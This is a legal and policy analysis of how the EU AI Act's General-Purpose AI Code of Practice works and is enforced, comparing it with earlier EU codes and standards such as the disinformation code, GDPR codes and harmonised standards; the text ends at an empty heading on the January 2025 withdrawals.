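# What earlier EU codes of conduct and standards show about enforcing safety duties on advanced AI models

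## What is a co-regulatory code, and what does the AI Act use one for?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models have extra safety duties because these models may carry systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. These duties take up less than a page of the Act. Most of the detail is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code). The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and companies are free to sign or ignore it.

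The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, sent its first requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers), according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A few months of enforcement is not much to judge by, but the EU has used codes and technical standards for decades, on subjects from toys to hate speech, and their record gives some basis for predicting how this code will turn out.

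### Codes, standards and the law behind them

A code, which EU laws call a code of conduct or a code of practice, is a set of written commitments that companies may choose to sign. It matters a great deal whether a law backs the code. The *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), between the European Parliament, Council and Commission, distinguishes self-regulation from co-regulation. Under self-regulation, companies and associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". No law requires companies to follow these guidelines, so a company that stops doing so breaks only a promise. Under co-regulation, a law fixes the objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field with reaching them. The law sets the duty, and a code or standard, written wholly or partly outside the legislature, specifies how to meet it.

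The clearest case of co-regulation is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only "essential requirements", such as that a machine must not injure its user, and left technical details, such as the thickness of a guard rail, to the standards bodies. A manufacturer that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities take it to have met the legal duty unless someone shows otherwise.

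The legal scholar Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, argued that the 2003 definitions were too rigid to describe what companies and officials were doing. His main example is advertising. In the early 1990s the Commission worried that differing national advertising codes would hinder the single market, and it challenged the industry to coordinate them or face detailed legislation. The industry set up the European Advertising Standards Alliance in 1992. No EU law required this, so it was formally self-regulation, but the industry acted under the Commission's threat of legislation. Co-regulation as defined in 2003 was rarely used outside product standards. The Commission had promised in 2002 to use it for environmental policy, but six years later there were no agreements of the promised kind, according to a review by Edward Best that Verbruggen cites.

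The GPAI Code is co-regulation in the most important sense, because the duty binds every provider of a model with systemic risk and only the signature is voluntary. It differs from the 2003 pattern in who wrote it. Under the 2003 agreement, the affected parties were to conclude agreements among themselves, whereas independent experts wrote the GPAI Code in a process open to companies and other interested groups, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

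### Why legislators hand over the detail

The 2003 agreement already gives the usual reasons for delegation. Rules arrive faster and are easier to change, legislators can concentrate on essentials, and people with experience of the field supply the rest. The case looks stronger for AI than for most products. The Act was finished before the first commercial models that write out long chains of reasoning went on sale in September 2024. The GPAI Code, written a year later, could include a commitment to let outside testers read that reasoning. Legislators could hardly have written such a rule in time, and amending the Act for each new kind of model would take years.

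Legislators give up control when they use co-regulation. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) records that in September 2003 a committee urged the Parliament to reject any law using co-regulation that lacked explicit provisions for verification and "call-back". Call-back is the power to object to what the private parties had agreed and ask for legislation instead. The legislators behind the AI Act kept a similar fallback. Under Article 56, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

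A fallback does not solve the problem of expertise, though. The people who know most about an advanced AI model mostly work for the company that sells it. Any drafting process that draws on their knowledge also lets them weaken the text, possibly so much that a signatory could hardly break it.

In the 2003 agreement, the three institutions also excluded both self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so on a literal reading the clause would have ruled out the GPAI Code. The clause is no obstacle today, because the institutions replaced the agreement with a new *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2016). But the worry behind it, that some questions are too important to settle outside a legislature, remains.

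Political support for pure self-regulation has weakened. After the banking crisis of 2008, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, declared that self-regulation as a cure for everything was over. Andrea Renda's figures, which Verbruggen reproduces, show that the Commission considered self-regulation as an option in 34% of its impact assessments in 2008 and 22% in 2009, while the share for co-regulation stayed at 21%. One year's drop is weak evidence, but it fits what came later, when the EU began passing laws to back codes that had started without any.

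### The safety duties and the compute threshold

Article 55 of the EU AI Act puts four duties on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
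- keep track of serious incidents, and report them and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The GPAI Code fills this gap for now. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Those that follow neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means.

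The European Commission gives two examples of systemic risk: models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and unintended loss of control over a model that acts autonomously. It is difficult to decide which models are capable enough to pose such risks, so the legislators chose a proxy. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic steps of arithmetic). This measure is useful because a provider can calculate it before any testing.

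A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses none, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

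In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Experts and national governments had asked for an update. The Commission can make one without reopening the Act, but had not then committed to doing so. Delegation allows officials to update rules quickly, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

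### What signatories of the safety chapter promise

The GPAI Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover duties on providers of GPAI models generally, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies covered by Article 55. That chapter contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

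A company that signs (a signatory) begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its rulebook for systemic risk. The framework describes when the company will test its models, what levels of risk it recognises, which safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The company must also estimate in the framework when its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it, and review it at least once a year after release.

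For each model there follows a cycle of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company adds other risks to the list, such as risks to democratic processes or privacy, if its own analysis identifies them. It tests the model, works out scenarios that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or just a word like "moderate". The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat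 the process.

Safeguards might include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, or opening access in stages. The company also names the attackers its security is intended to keep out, who must include insiders and outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption seems sensible, since there is little point in guarding such a model.

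The result of all this work goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. (A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it hands over an interim version.) The report contains:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
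- the safeguards in place and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The company must provide an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

Signatories commit to monitoring a model after its release. They also commit to giving independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

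Inside the company, somebody must own the risks, somebody else must monitor how the owners manage them, and a board or similar body must oversee the whole process and receive assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is devoted to interpreting that one commitment. The last commitment covers record-keeping and public summaries, but signatories have to publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

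The deadlines are precise and easy to check. The code is much looser on the central question of how much risk is acceptable, because each signatory writes its own criteria. The legislature delegates to the code's drafters, who then delegate to the company. Samwald and colleagues limit this freedom by calling for measurable risk levels for the four compulsory risks, a written justification of the criteria, and methods that are at least state of the art. Whether those limits hold depends on someone at the AI Office reading the justification and being prepared to reject it.

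### The earlier codes and standards

Six earlier instruments are useful comparisons. Two of them began as voluntary codes and now fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Another group comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A notified body, which is a private organisation authorised by a member state, checks some of the riskier products covered by harmonised standards before they are sold.

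| Instrument | Year | Subject | Law behind it? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation code | 2018, new version 2022 | False and misleading content on online platforms | None at first; the DSA since 2025 | Signatories report on themselves to the Commission; since 2025, outside auditors for the largest platforms |
| Hate speech code | 2016, new version 2025 | Removal of illegal hate speech by online platforms | Criminal law against the speech itself; the DSA since 2025 | Mainly civil society groups, which report posts and record what happens |
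| GDPR codes | Since 2018 | Handling of personal data in a given industry | Yes, the GDPR | Accredited monitoring bodies and data protection authorities |
| Harmonised standards | Since 1985 | Mostly product safety | Yes, EU product laws | The manufacturer or a notified body; national authorities after sale |
| Car makers' CO2 commitment | 1998 | Average emissions of new cars | None setting a limit | The Commission and the car makers jointly |
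| Phone charger agreement | 2009 | A common charger for mobile phones | None | The companies, reporting to the Commission |

The GPAI Code most resembles the GDPR codes and the harmonised standards, because a binding duty backed it from the start. Its subject is closer to that of the platform codes, which also set out how a handful of very large, mostly American companies should manage harms that are hard to measure. The car and charger agreements show what companies do when the only pressure to keep a promise is the possibility of a future law.

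### Four tests

Any comparison between chargers and disinformation is rough, and it requires measures that mean the same thing in each case. The basis for most of these measures is in the 2003 agreement, where the institutions asked about how representative the parties were, follow-up, non-compliance and the general interest.

Uptake is the share of companies within the code's scope that have signed it, or the signatories' market share where companies differ greatly in size. A company that signs only part of a code counts as a partial signatory. For example, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the GPAI Code.

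Monitoring concerns whether anyone besides the signatory can find out if it kept its commitments. Strong monitoring relies on data that an outsider collects or verifies, in a form that allows comparison between companies and over time. A report that a company writes about itself scores low, however long it is. Under Article 56, the AI Office should aim to get regular reports from signatories, with key performance indicators "as appropriate", which leaves wide discretion over the indicators.

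One can measure enforcement by counting the consequences for companies that fell short, such as fines, orders or expulsion from the code, and by checking how long they took. But if fear of a fine makes every company comply, there will be no fines to count. An absence of penalties is therefore a bad sign only if monitoring shows that companies were breaking their commitments, or is too poor to rule that out.

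Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because an industry's influence is hard to distinguish from its expertise from the outside. The most practical measure is to compare successive drafts with the final text and count the adopted changes that industry requested and other participants opposed. It also helps to know who drafted the text and who attended the meetings. Some changes that companies request are improvements, so the count can only identify passages where someone must judge whether the change harmed the public.

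## What does signing the GPAI Code change in law?

Signing the GPAI Code does not change a company's legal duties, because Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act apply whether or not it signs. Signing changes how the company shows that it has met those duties, and probably how many questions the Commission asks, which is less than some early commentary on the code suggested.

### Three ways to show compliance

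Article 53 applies to GPAI providers in general and covers matters such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds the four safety duties for models with systemic risk. Each has a paragraph on proof, Article 53(4) and Article 55(2), in almost the same words. A provider has three options:

- rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published;
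- follow a harmonised standard, which grants a presumption of conformity to the extent that it covers the duties;
- do neither, and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Nobody can use the standards option yet because no harmonised standard for GPAI models exists. The Commission had not requested one when the code came out.

The word "until" could cause trouble. Suppose the first standard covers cybersecurity but not model evaluation. Under a literal reading, providers could no longer rely on the code once that standard was published, and they would gain a presumption of conformity only for cybersecurity. For evaluation they would have neither. The wording allows this reading, though the Commission seems very unlikely to insist on it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, treats the clause as a threat to the whole code because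 formal standards could displace everything the drafters had agreed. It favours a regularly updated code, arguing that standards struggle to keep up with the technology.

A company can rely on the code only for the chapters it has signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the Commission announced that xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Article 56(7) of the EU AI Act provides only for the opposite case, where a company whose models carry no systemic risk limits its signature to the Article 53 duties. The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature anyway, and it isn't obvious who would challenge this in court.

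### No presumption from the code

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a standard gains legal effect when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The citation shifts the burden of evidence, so a company that follows the standard can point to a shared method that others have already evaluated instead of defending every detail of its own approach.

The GPAI Code does not do the same for its signatories, even after the AI Office has found it adequate. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says that it does. The mistake is understandable, because outsiders write both codes and standards, and the Commission publicly endorses both, assessing a code as adequate or citing a standard.

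But the text of the Act weighs against this reading. In Articles 53(4) and 55(2), the presumption of conformity appears only in the sentence about harmonised standards. If the legislators had wanted to give codes the same presumption, they could have used the same wording for them.

The code's drafters did not claim a presumption either. Its objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, say that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That wording doesn't settle the dispute on its own, because a presumption that the authorities can rebut isn't conclusive evidence, so a code could carry one and still include the same disclaimer.

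The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that has been in force since 27 July 2026, settles that signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Its Recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and can't create a rule, but this one matches the rule already in Articles 53 and 55. The Act's other code of practice, on marking AI-generated content, has the same status. The Commission assessed that code as adequate on 8 July 2026, but according to *Watermarking* (2026), adhering to it gives neither a presumption nor conclusive evidence of conformity.

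Adherence to the code is still evidence of compliance, and probably good evidence, since the Commission has found that the code covers the duties. The Commission can weigh it against whatever else it knows about the company, without first having to overturn a presumption of compliance.

### What the adequacy assessment decides

Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published positive assessments of the GPAI Code on 1 August 2025, one day before those obligations began to apply.

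The assessment concerns the text of the code. It doesn't show that any signatory has kept its promises, or that every measure in the code is legally necessary. A company that fully follows a code should meet the duties the code covers, but another company might meet them in a different way, because otherwise the option of "alternative adequate means" would have no purpose.

Until this summer, it was also unclear whether an adequacy assessment was enough to make a code "approved". This mattered because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to show alternative means of compliance. Article 56(6) contained two procedures, the adequacy assessment and a more formal one in which the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act (a binding measure adopted under powers that an existing law gives the Commission). Only the formal procedure used the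 word "approve". Read literally, this meant that a company that signed a code with only an adequacy assessment had not joined an approved code, and was legally no better off than a company that had refused to sign.

In its July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, the Commission took the more generous view that providers can rely on a code assessed as adequate. The European Union confirmed this in the Omnibus, which deleted the formal procedure. Recital 41 refers to reliance on codes "assessed as adequate". (It cites Article 54(2), on providers' authorised representatives, but this is evidently an error for Article 55(2).) Articles 53 and 55 still use the word "approved", which can now refer only to the adequacy assessment.

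This part of the Act raises many such puzzles. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* introduces a legal commentary that sets out the strongest arguments on each side and begins with the chapter on GPAI models. Grigorov and Stewart wrote its part on Article 56.

The Omnibus also changed who assesses a code. Previously the AI Office and the Board did so together. Now the Commission does, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion as it is required to, so the member states advise on the decision instead of sharing it. The Commission must also keep evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives, which gives it a reason to reconsider the code if it does not.

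### More trust, fewer questions and perhaps a smaller fine

In the same July 2025 guidelines, the Commission promised signatories increased trust and said it would focus on whether they keep their commitments. Providers that don't sign have to report their alternative measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information. This is how the Commission intends to use its discretion, and Article 56 doesn't require it to give signatories this trust.

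The promise addresses a worry raised in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, published a few months before the guidelines, that companies might refuse to sign because they expected the Commission to act first against signatories that failed to comply. The guidelines are meant to reverse this incentive by sending more questions to companies that don't sign.

A signatory to the Code has accepted a list of specific promises, many with deadlines. A regulator can check whether a report arrived on time much more easily than it can judge whether a non-signatory's unfamiliar testing programme is "adequate". If its staff is limited, it may therefore find the signatories' failures first.

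Signing may also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission has indicated that it may treat commitments carried out in line with the code as a mitigating factor.

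*The AI Act's GPAI Code* accepts that such mitigation is possible but warns that signatories may face additional penalties for breaking their commitments. The warning goes too far, because breaking the code is not one of the grounds for a fine under Article 101. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, failing to comply with an information request, disregarding a measure the Commission has ordered, or refusing access to a model.

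Breaking a commitment could still hurt a company indirectly. The Commission can impose these fines only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and a company that promised in writing to run a test will find it harder to argue that it did not know the test mattered.

### Can the Commission bind companies that don't sign?

The legislators originally gave the Commission two ways to do this, and one of them has gone.

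The EU AI Act no longer provides for "general validity". The old Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Act never defined the phrase, and lawyers could read it in two ways.

On the stronger reading, general validity would have made the code binding on every provider, signatory or not. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares this with German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to a whole sector so that employers outside the agreement don't undercut those inside it. A good structural argument for this reading is that the Commission can write rules for everyone if a code fails, so it would be odd if it could never extend a successful code to everyone. On a milder reading, general validity would have left the code's legal weight unchanged but removed the other ways of showing compliance,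 which would have had nearly the same effect on non-signatories.

The weaker reading comes from the GDPR, which also uses the phrase "general validity". National authorities enforce the GDPR, and general validity there makes an approved code valid across the whole EU but doesn't force anybody to join. In the AI Act, this meaning would leave general validity with almost no effect, because the Commission alone supervises GPAI providers and its adequacy assessment already counts everywhere in the EU.

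*The AI Act's GPAI Code* leans towards the stronger reading but accepts that both are defensible. The legislators seem to have preferred the weaker one. Recital 41 of the European Union's Omnibus justifies the deletion on the ground that codes have little legal effect and so do not strictly need an implementing act. Legislators would be unlikely to give that reason if they thought they were removing a power to bind an entire industry. Under either reading, the Commission can no longer threaten to use general validity against a large provider that stays outside the code.

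The remaining route is "common rules" under Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act. The Commission writes these rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and adopts them by implementing act after a vote by a committee of national representatives. They would apply to all providers, whether or not they had signed a code. The Commission may adopt them only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deems the code inadequate after its assessment.

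The code was ready in July 2025, so only a finding that it is inadequate could now open this route. The August 2025 deadline is more naturally read as applying only to finalising the code, especially as the Commission has a continuing duty to evaluate how codes perform. One could argue that the deadline also applies to a finding of inadequacy, in which case the power has lapsed.

Even so, common rules are poorly suited to dealing with a company that refuses to sign. The refusal is not a ground for adopting them. The Commission would first have to declare inadequate a code that it has endorsed and that the signatories have built their compliance around. It might do that if the code as a whole had failed, but it would be unlikely to do so because of one provider.

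### How the code compares with other EU instruments

The GPAI Code's legal weight is close to that of the GDPR and DSA codes, and well short of a harmonised standard's.

| Instrument | Official step | What following it is worth | Other legal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code (AI Act, Article 56) | The Commission assesses it as adequate | A way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption | The Commission considers code commitments when it sets a fine |
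| GDPR code (GDPR, Article 40) | A data protection authority approves it | One element in demonstrating compliance | Authorities consider adherence when they set a fine; a monitoring body can suspend or exclude a member |
| DSA code (DSA, Article 45) | The Commission and a board of national regulators assess whether it meets its aims | A possible way to reduce systemic risks, with no presumption | Independent auditors check the commitments of the largest platforms |
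| Harmonised standard (AI Act, Article 40) | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | A presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | An authority that disagrees has to rebut the presumption |

The GDPR code is the most similar to the GPAI Code, since companies use both to show that they comply with duties they have whether or not they sign. But the GDPR requires an accredited body to monitor private companies that join a code and to act when a member breaks the rules. Article 56 of the AI Act creates no such body for the GPAI Code, so the AI Office may be the only one checking whether signatories follow it, if it checks at all.

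The DSA is tougher than the AI Act on companies that don't join a code. Under one of the DSA's recitals, the Commission may count a very large platform's unexplained refusal to join against it when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. The AI Act has no equivalent. A GPAI provider that declines to sign the Code can expect more questions, but it doesn't have to give a reason for declining.

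### A worked case: two providers skip an outside evaluation

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a model with systemic risk after testing it only with their own staff. Only Alder has signed the safety chapter. Suppose also that the chapter calls for independent outsiders to evaluate the model in this situation, and that none of its exceptions applies. The Commission wants to fine both companies for inadequate testing.

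Whichever company it pursues, the Commission has to show that the company's testing fell short of Article 55 and that the company was at least negligent. Showing only that no outsider tested the model isn't enough. Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the recital that explains it allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

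The Commission starts with a good deal of evidence against Alder. Alder's Model Report will contain no outside evaluation, so the Commission should be able to see the gap without an investigation. It can then establish that Alder broke its commitment. Alder therefore cannot use its easiest defence, that it followed the code, and must explain why its internal tests were good enough.

The Commission needs more than the broken commitment to make its case, because Alder can argue that outside evaluation was a voluntary extra that the law doesn't require. The same argument arose during the drafting of the code, when companies objected to obligations that went beyond the Act and civil society groups pressed for mandatory outside assessment. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* proposed a "firewall" under which the Commission would never punish a company for failing to deliver such extras, because companies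 would otherwise stop offering them. The Act contains no firewall, but it doesn't turn every promise in the code into a legal duty either. The Commission would have to answer Alder on the substance, for example by showing that outside evaluation had become part of the state of the art, or that Alder's own testers had missed a danger that competent outsiders would have found.

Because Birch didn't sign the Code, the Commission can't cite a broken promise. It has to ask Birch how it complies, and Article 55(2) then obliges Birch to demonstrate that its alternative means are adequate. If Birch sends nothing, or only generalities, it hasn't demonstrated this, and the Commission's task is fairly easy. If Birch describes a large and competent internal testing programme, the Commission needs technical grounds for calling it inadequate, and may have to run its own evaluation of the model to find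 them.

The code is the obvious benchmark for "adequate", since the Commission has already accepted that it covers the duty. Birch can correctly reply that the code is only one way to comply with the law and that Birch never agreed to follow it, but it still has to show that its internal tests did the same job.

If both lose, Alder can ask for credit for the commitments it kept, though it is unlikely to get any for the one it broke. Birch has no code commitments for the Commission to consider.

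The lack of a presumption matters more to a company that follows the code. Suppose a third provider, Cedar, signs the code and hires outside evaluators, who do a superficial job. If Cedar had followed a harmonised standard on evaluation, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption that Cedar had met its duty. Under the code, the Commission can treat the outside evaluation as one piece of evidence, find it weak, and conclude that the testing as a whole was inadequate.

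## Did the disinformation code change what platforms did?

The disinformation code began in 2018 as self-regulation and became co-regulation on 1 July 2025, when it became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework. The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate. The code's history therefore shows how the same companies treated much the same commitments before and after those commitments had legal backing.

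Under the code, the companies labelled posts, worked with fact-checkers and opened some data to researchers. Nobody knows whether Europeans saw less disinformation as a result, because the companies never reported the figures that would show it. In January 2025, a few months before the code was due to gain legal force, the companies withdrew almost a third of their promises under it.

### Two versions of the code

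The Commission initiated the first version of the disinformation code in 2018, and platform companies and advertising associations signed it. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) recounts how the Commission, academic researchers and a group of European media regulators each examined the code over the next three years and reached similar conclusions. Some commitments were vague and others left gaps. The code had no measurable objectives, and nobody independent verified what the platforms claimed. A 2021 study of the pandemic period found that the platforms' actions did not always match their claims.

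The Commission issued guidance in 2021 on strengthening the code, and a much more detailed version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Six of its nine sections deal with disinformation: cutting off its advertising money, making political advertising transparent, acting against fake accounts and similar manipulation, and helping users, researchers and fact-checkers. The other three cover how the code is run, including a public website for reports, a permanent task force and rules on monitoring.

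Companies could choose which measures to subscribe to. In 2022, services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok subscribed to an average of 78 of 132 possible measures, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The total includes four commitments that the group, itself a signatory of the code, counted as measures. Some of the remaining measures didn't apply to these services because they were meant for others, such as search engines or fact-checking organisations.

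Twitter signed the 2022 code too, but Elon Musk owned the company by the time its first report was due. The report had many empty sections, and some of the rest looked like text copied from Twitter's website. In May 2023 the company left the code. This broke no rule, because the code's preamble allows any signatory to withdraw. The Commission's remaining leverage came from the DSA. In December 2023 it opened proceedings under that law against the company, by then called X, partly over information manipulation.

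### What companies had to report

The 2022 code attached two kinds of reporting requirement to its measures. Companies describe what they did under a "qualitative reporting element" and give a number, often for each member state, under a "service level indicator". On media literacy, for example, a company describes the tools it offers and reports how many times people saw them and how users interacted with them. The largest platforms file these reports every six months on a common template, which representatives of the media regulators developed in consultation with the signatories.

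This was an improvement on the first code. According to Democracy Reporting International, the reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to the platforms for public data under the DSA, and how many the platforms had turned down.

The indicators mostly count what a company did, though, such as how many posts it labelled or how many accounts it removed. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit long sceptical of the code, objects that such figures measure activity, not impact. Whether stopping ten harmful incidents is a good result depends on whether there were ten to stop or a hundred. If a platform removes more fake accounts than before, it may have become better at finding them, or it may have more of them.

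The drafters had foreseen this. Commitment 41 calls for "structural indicators" to show whether the code was reducing the spread of disinformation, on each platform and across the EU. The first set was due within nine months of signing, but the working group responsible had no workable proposal by then. The company TrustLab ran a pilot in three countries. It searched each platform for keywords linked to disinformation and measured what share of the results was false or misleading. This method allows a fair comparison between platforms, but most people find posts through a personalised feed, not by searching. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, suggested a broader set of indicators, but Mündges and Park considered some of them too vague to use.

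*Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) reports that the Commission and the board of national regulators were still asking for structural indicators in February 2025, when they endorsed the code under the DSA. Some of the delay is understandable, because researchers disagree about how common disinformation is and how much it influences people, so any indicator would have been open to dispute. But the companies hold most of the data that could settle the matter, and they had little reason to quickly produce a number that might embarrass them. Measuring results is harder still for the GPAI Code, because catastrophes that safeguards prevent can't be counted.

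### How the reports scored

Mündges and Park led the first comprehensive check of the platforms' reports under the 2022 code, 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two coders graded the answers for each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors settled disagreements. The average grade was 1.9, slightly below "adequate". Where a measure asked for a description, the answer was missing or incomplete 55% of the time. Where it asked for figures, at least some were missing 64% of the time. Twitter's reports worsened the results, but even without them these rates were 49% for descriptions and 58% for figures.

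Some of the answers did not address the question. When asked about tools for media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta estimated around 5% for its own platforms. Mündges and Park call TikTok's number implausibly low, but they could not check it.

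These were the first reports to use a new template, and the grades involve judgement. Mündges and Park also assessed the companies' reporting, which is only loosely connected to their conduct, so a company that moderated content very well but reported on it carelessly would have scored badly.

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), written for EDMO, assessed companies' reports for the first half of 2024 on eight commitments concerning users, researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers per service rated how complete and verifiable the reports were, checking claims against outside sources where they could. Separately, 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey on how useful the companies' efforts were in practice.

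| Company | Reports on eight commitments | Experts on help for users | Experts on help for fact-checkers | Experts on help for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | Good | Good | Good |
| Meta | 6 partial, 2 low | Mixed | Good | Excellent |
| TikTok | 2 high, 6 partial | Fair | Very poor | Poor |
| Microsoft | 8 low | Poor | Poor | Very poor |

TikTok's reports were rated best, with no "low" ratings, but the fact-checkers and researchers who dealt with the company thought little of its help. Meta's reports were rated lower, but fact-checkers and researchers thought better of its help. If the quality of a company's reports is such a poor guide to how it treats the people it promised to help, a regulator that relies on those reports will reward companies for reporting well, even when they provide little help.

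The survey is thin, however. The experts described 103 tools, partnerships and agreements, of which 63 involved Meta and only seven Microsoft. Some of the worst marks reflect countries where a platform offered nothing to assess. Botan and Meyer add that Microsoft's results should be read in light of its services' particular risks. The reviewers' ratings are also a little unreliable, since TikTok's media literacy work is rated "high" in the summary but "partial" in the detailed chapter. "Effectiveness" here means the opinion of professionals in the field, not a measured change in what users saw or believed.

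*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) examines the fact-checkers more closely, using a February 2025 survey of 41 of them in 21 EU countries. They had 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. Their most common complaint was that they rarely learned whether a platform had labelled a post they had checked or shown it to fewer people, so they couldn't judge whether their work had any effect. Botan concludes that the platforms' cooperation is more performance than substance. The numbers of respondents and agreements match the fact-checking part of the 2025 survey, so the paper adds detail to that evidence but doesn't independently confirm it.

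*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), published by the fact-checkers' association, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), was harsher. It assessed the platforms' reports for the second half of 2024 and found that none fully complied with the commitments on fact-checking. It rated Meta's programme among the best in many respects, but found that LinkedIn relied on a single partner to cover all of Europe and that YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checks into its service. Six months earlier, Botan and Meyer had given Google, including YouTube, a "high" for that kind of integration. EFCSN's members have an interest here, as many fact-checkers depend on platforms for money. Still, when two groups of specialists can reach opposite conclusions from a company's successive reports, the reports are not a reliable basis for judging compliance.

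### The withdrawals of January 2025

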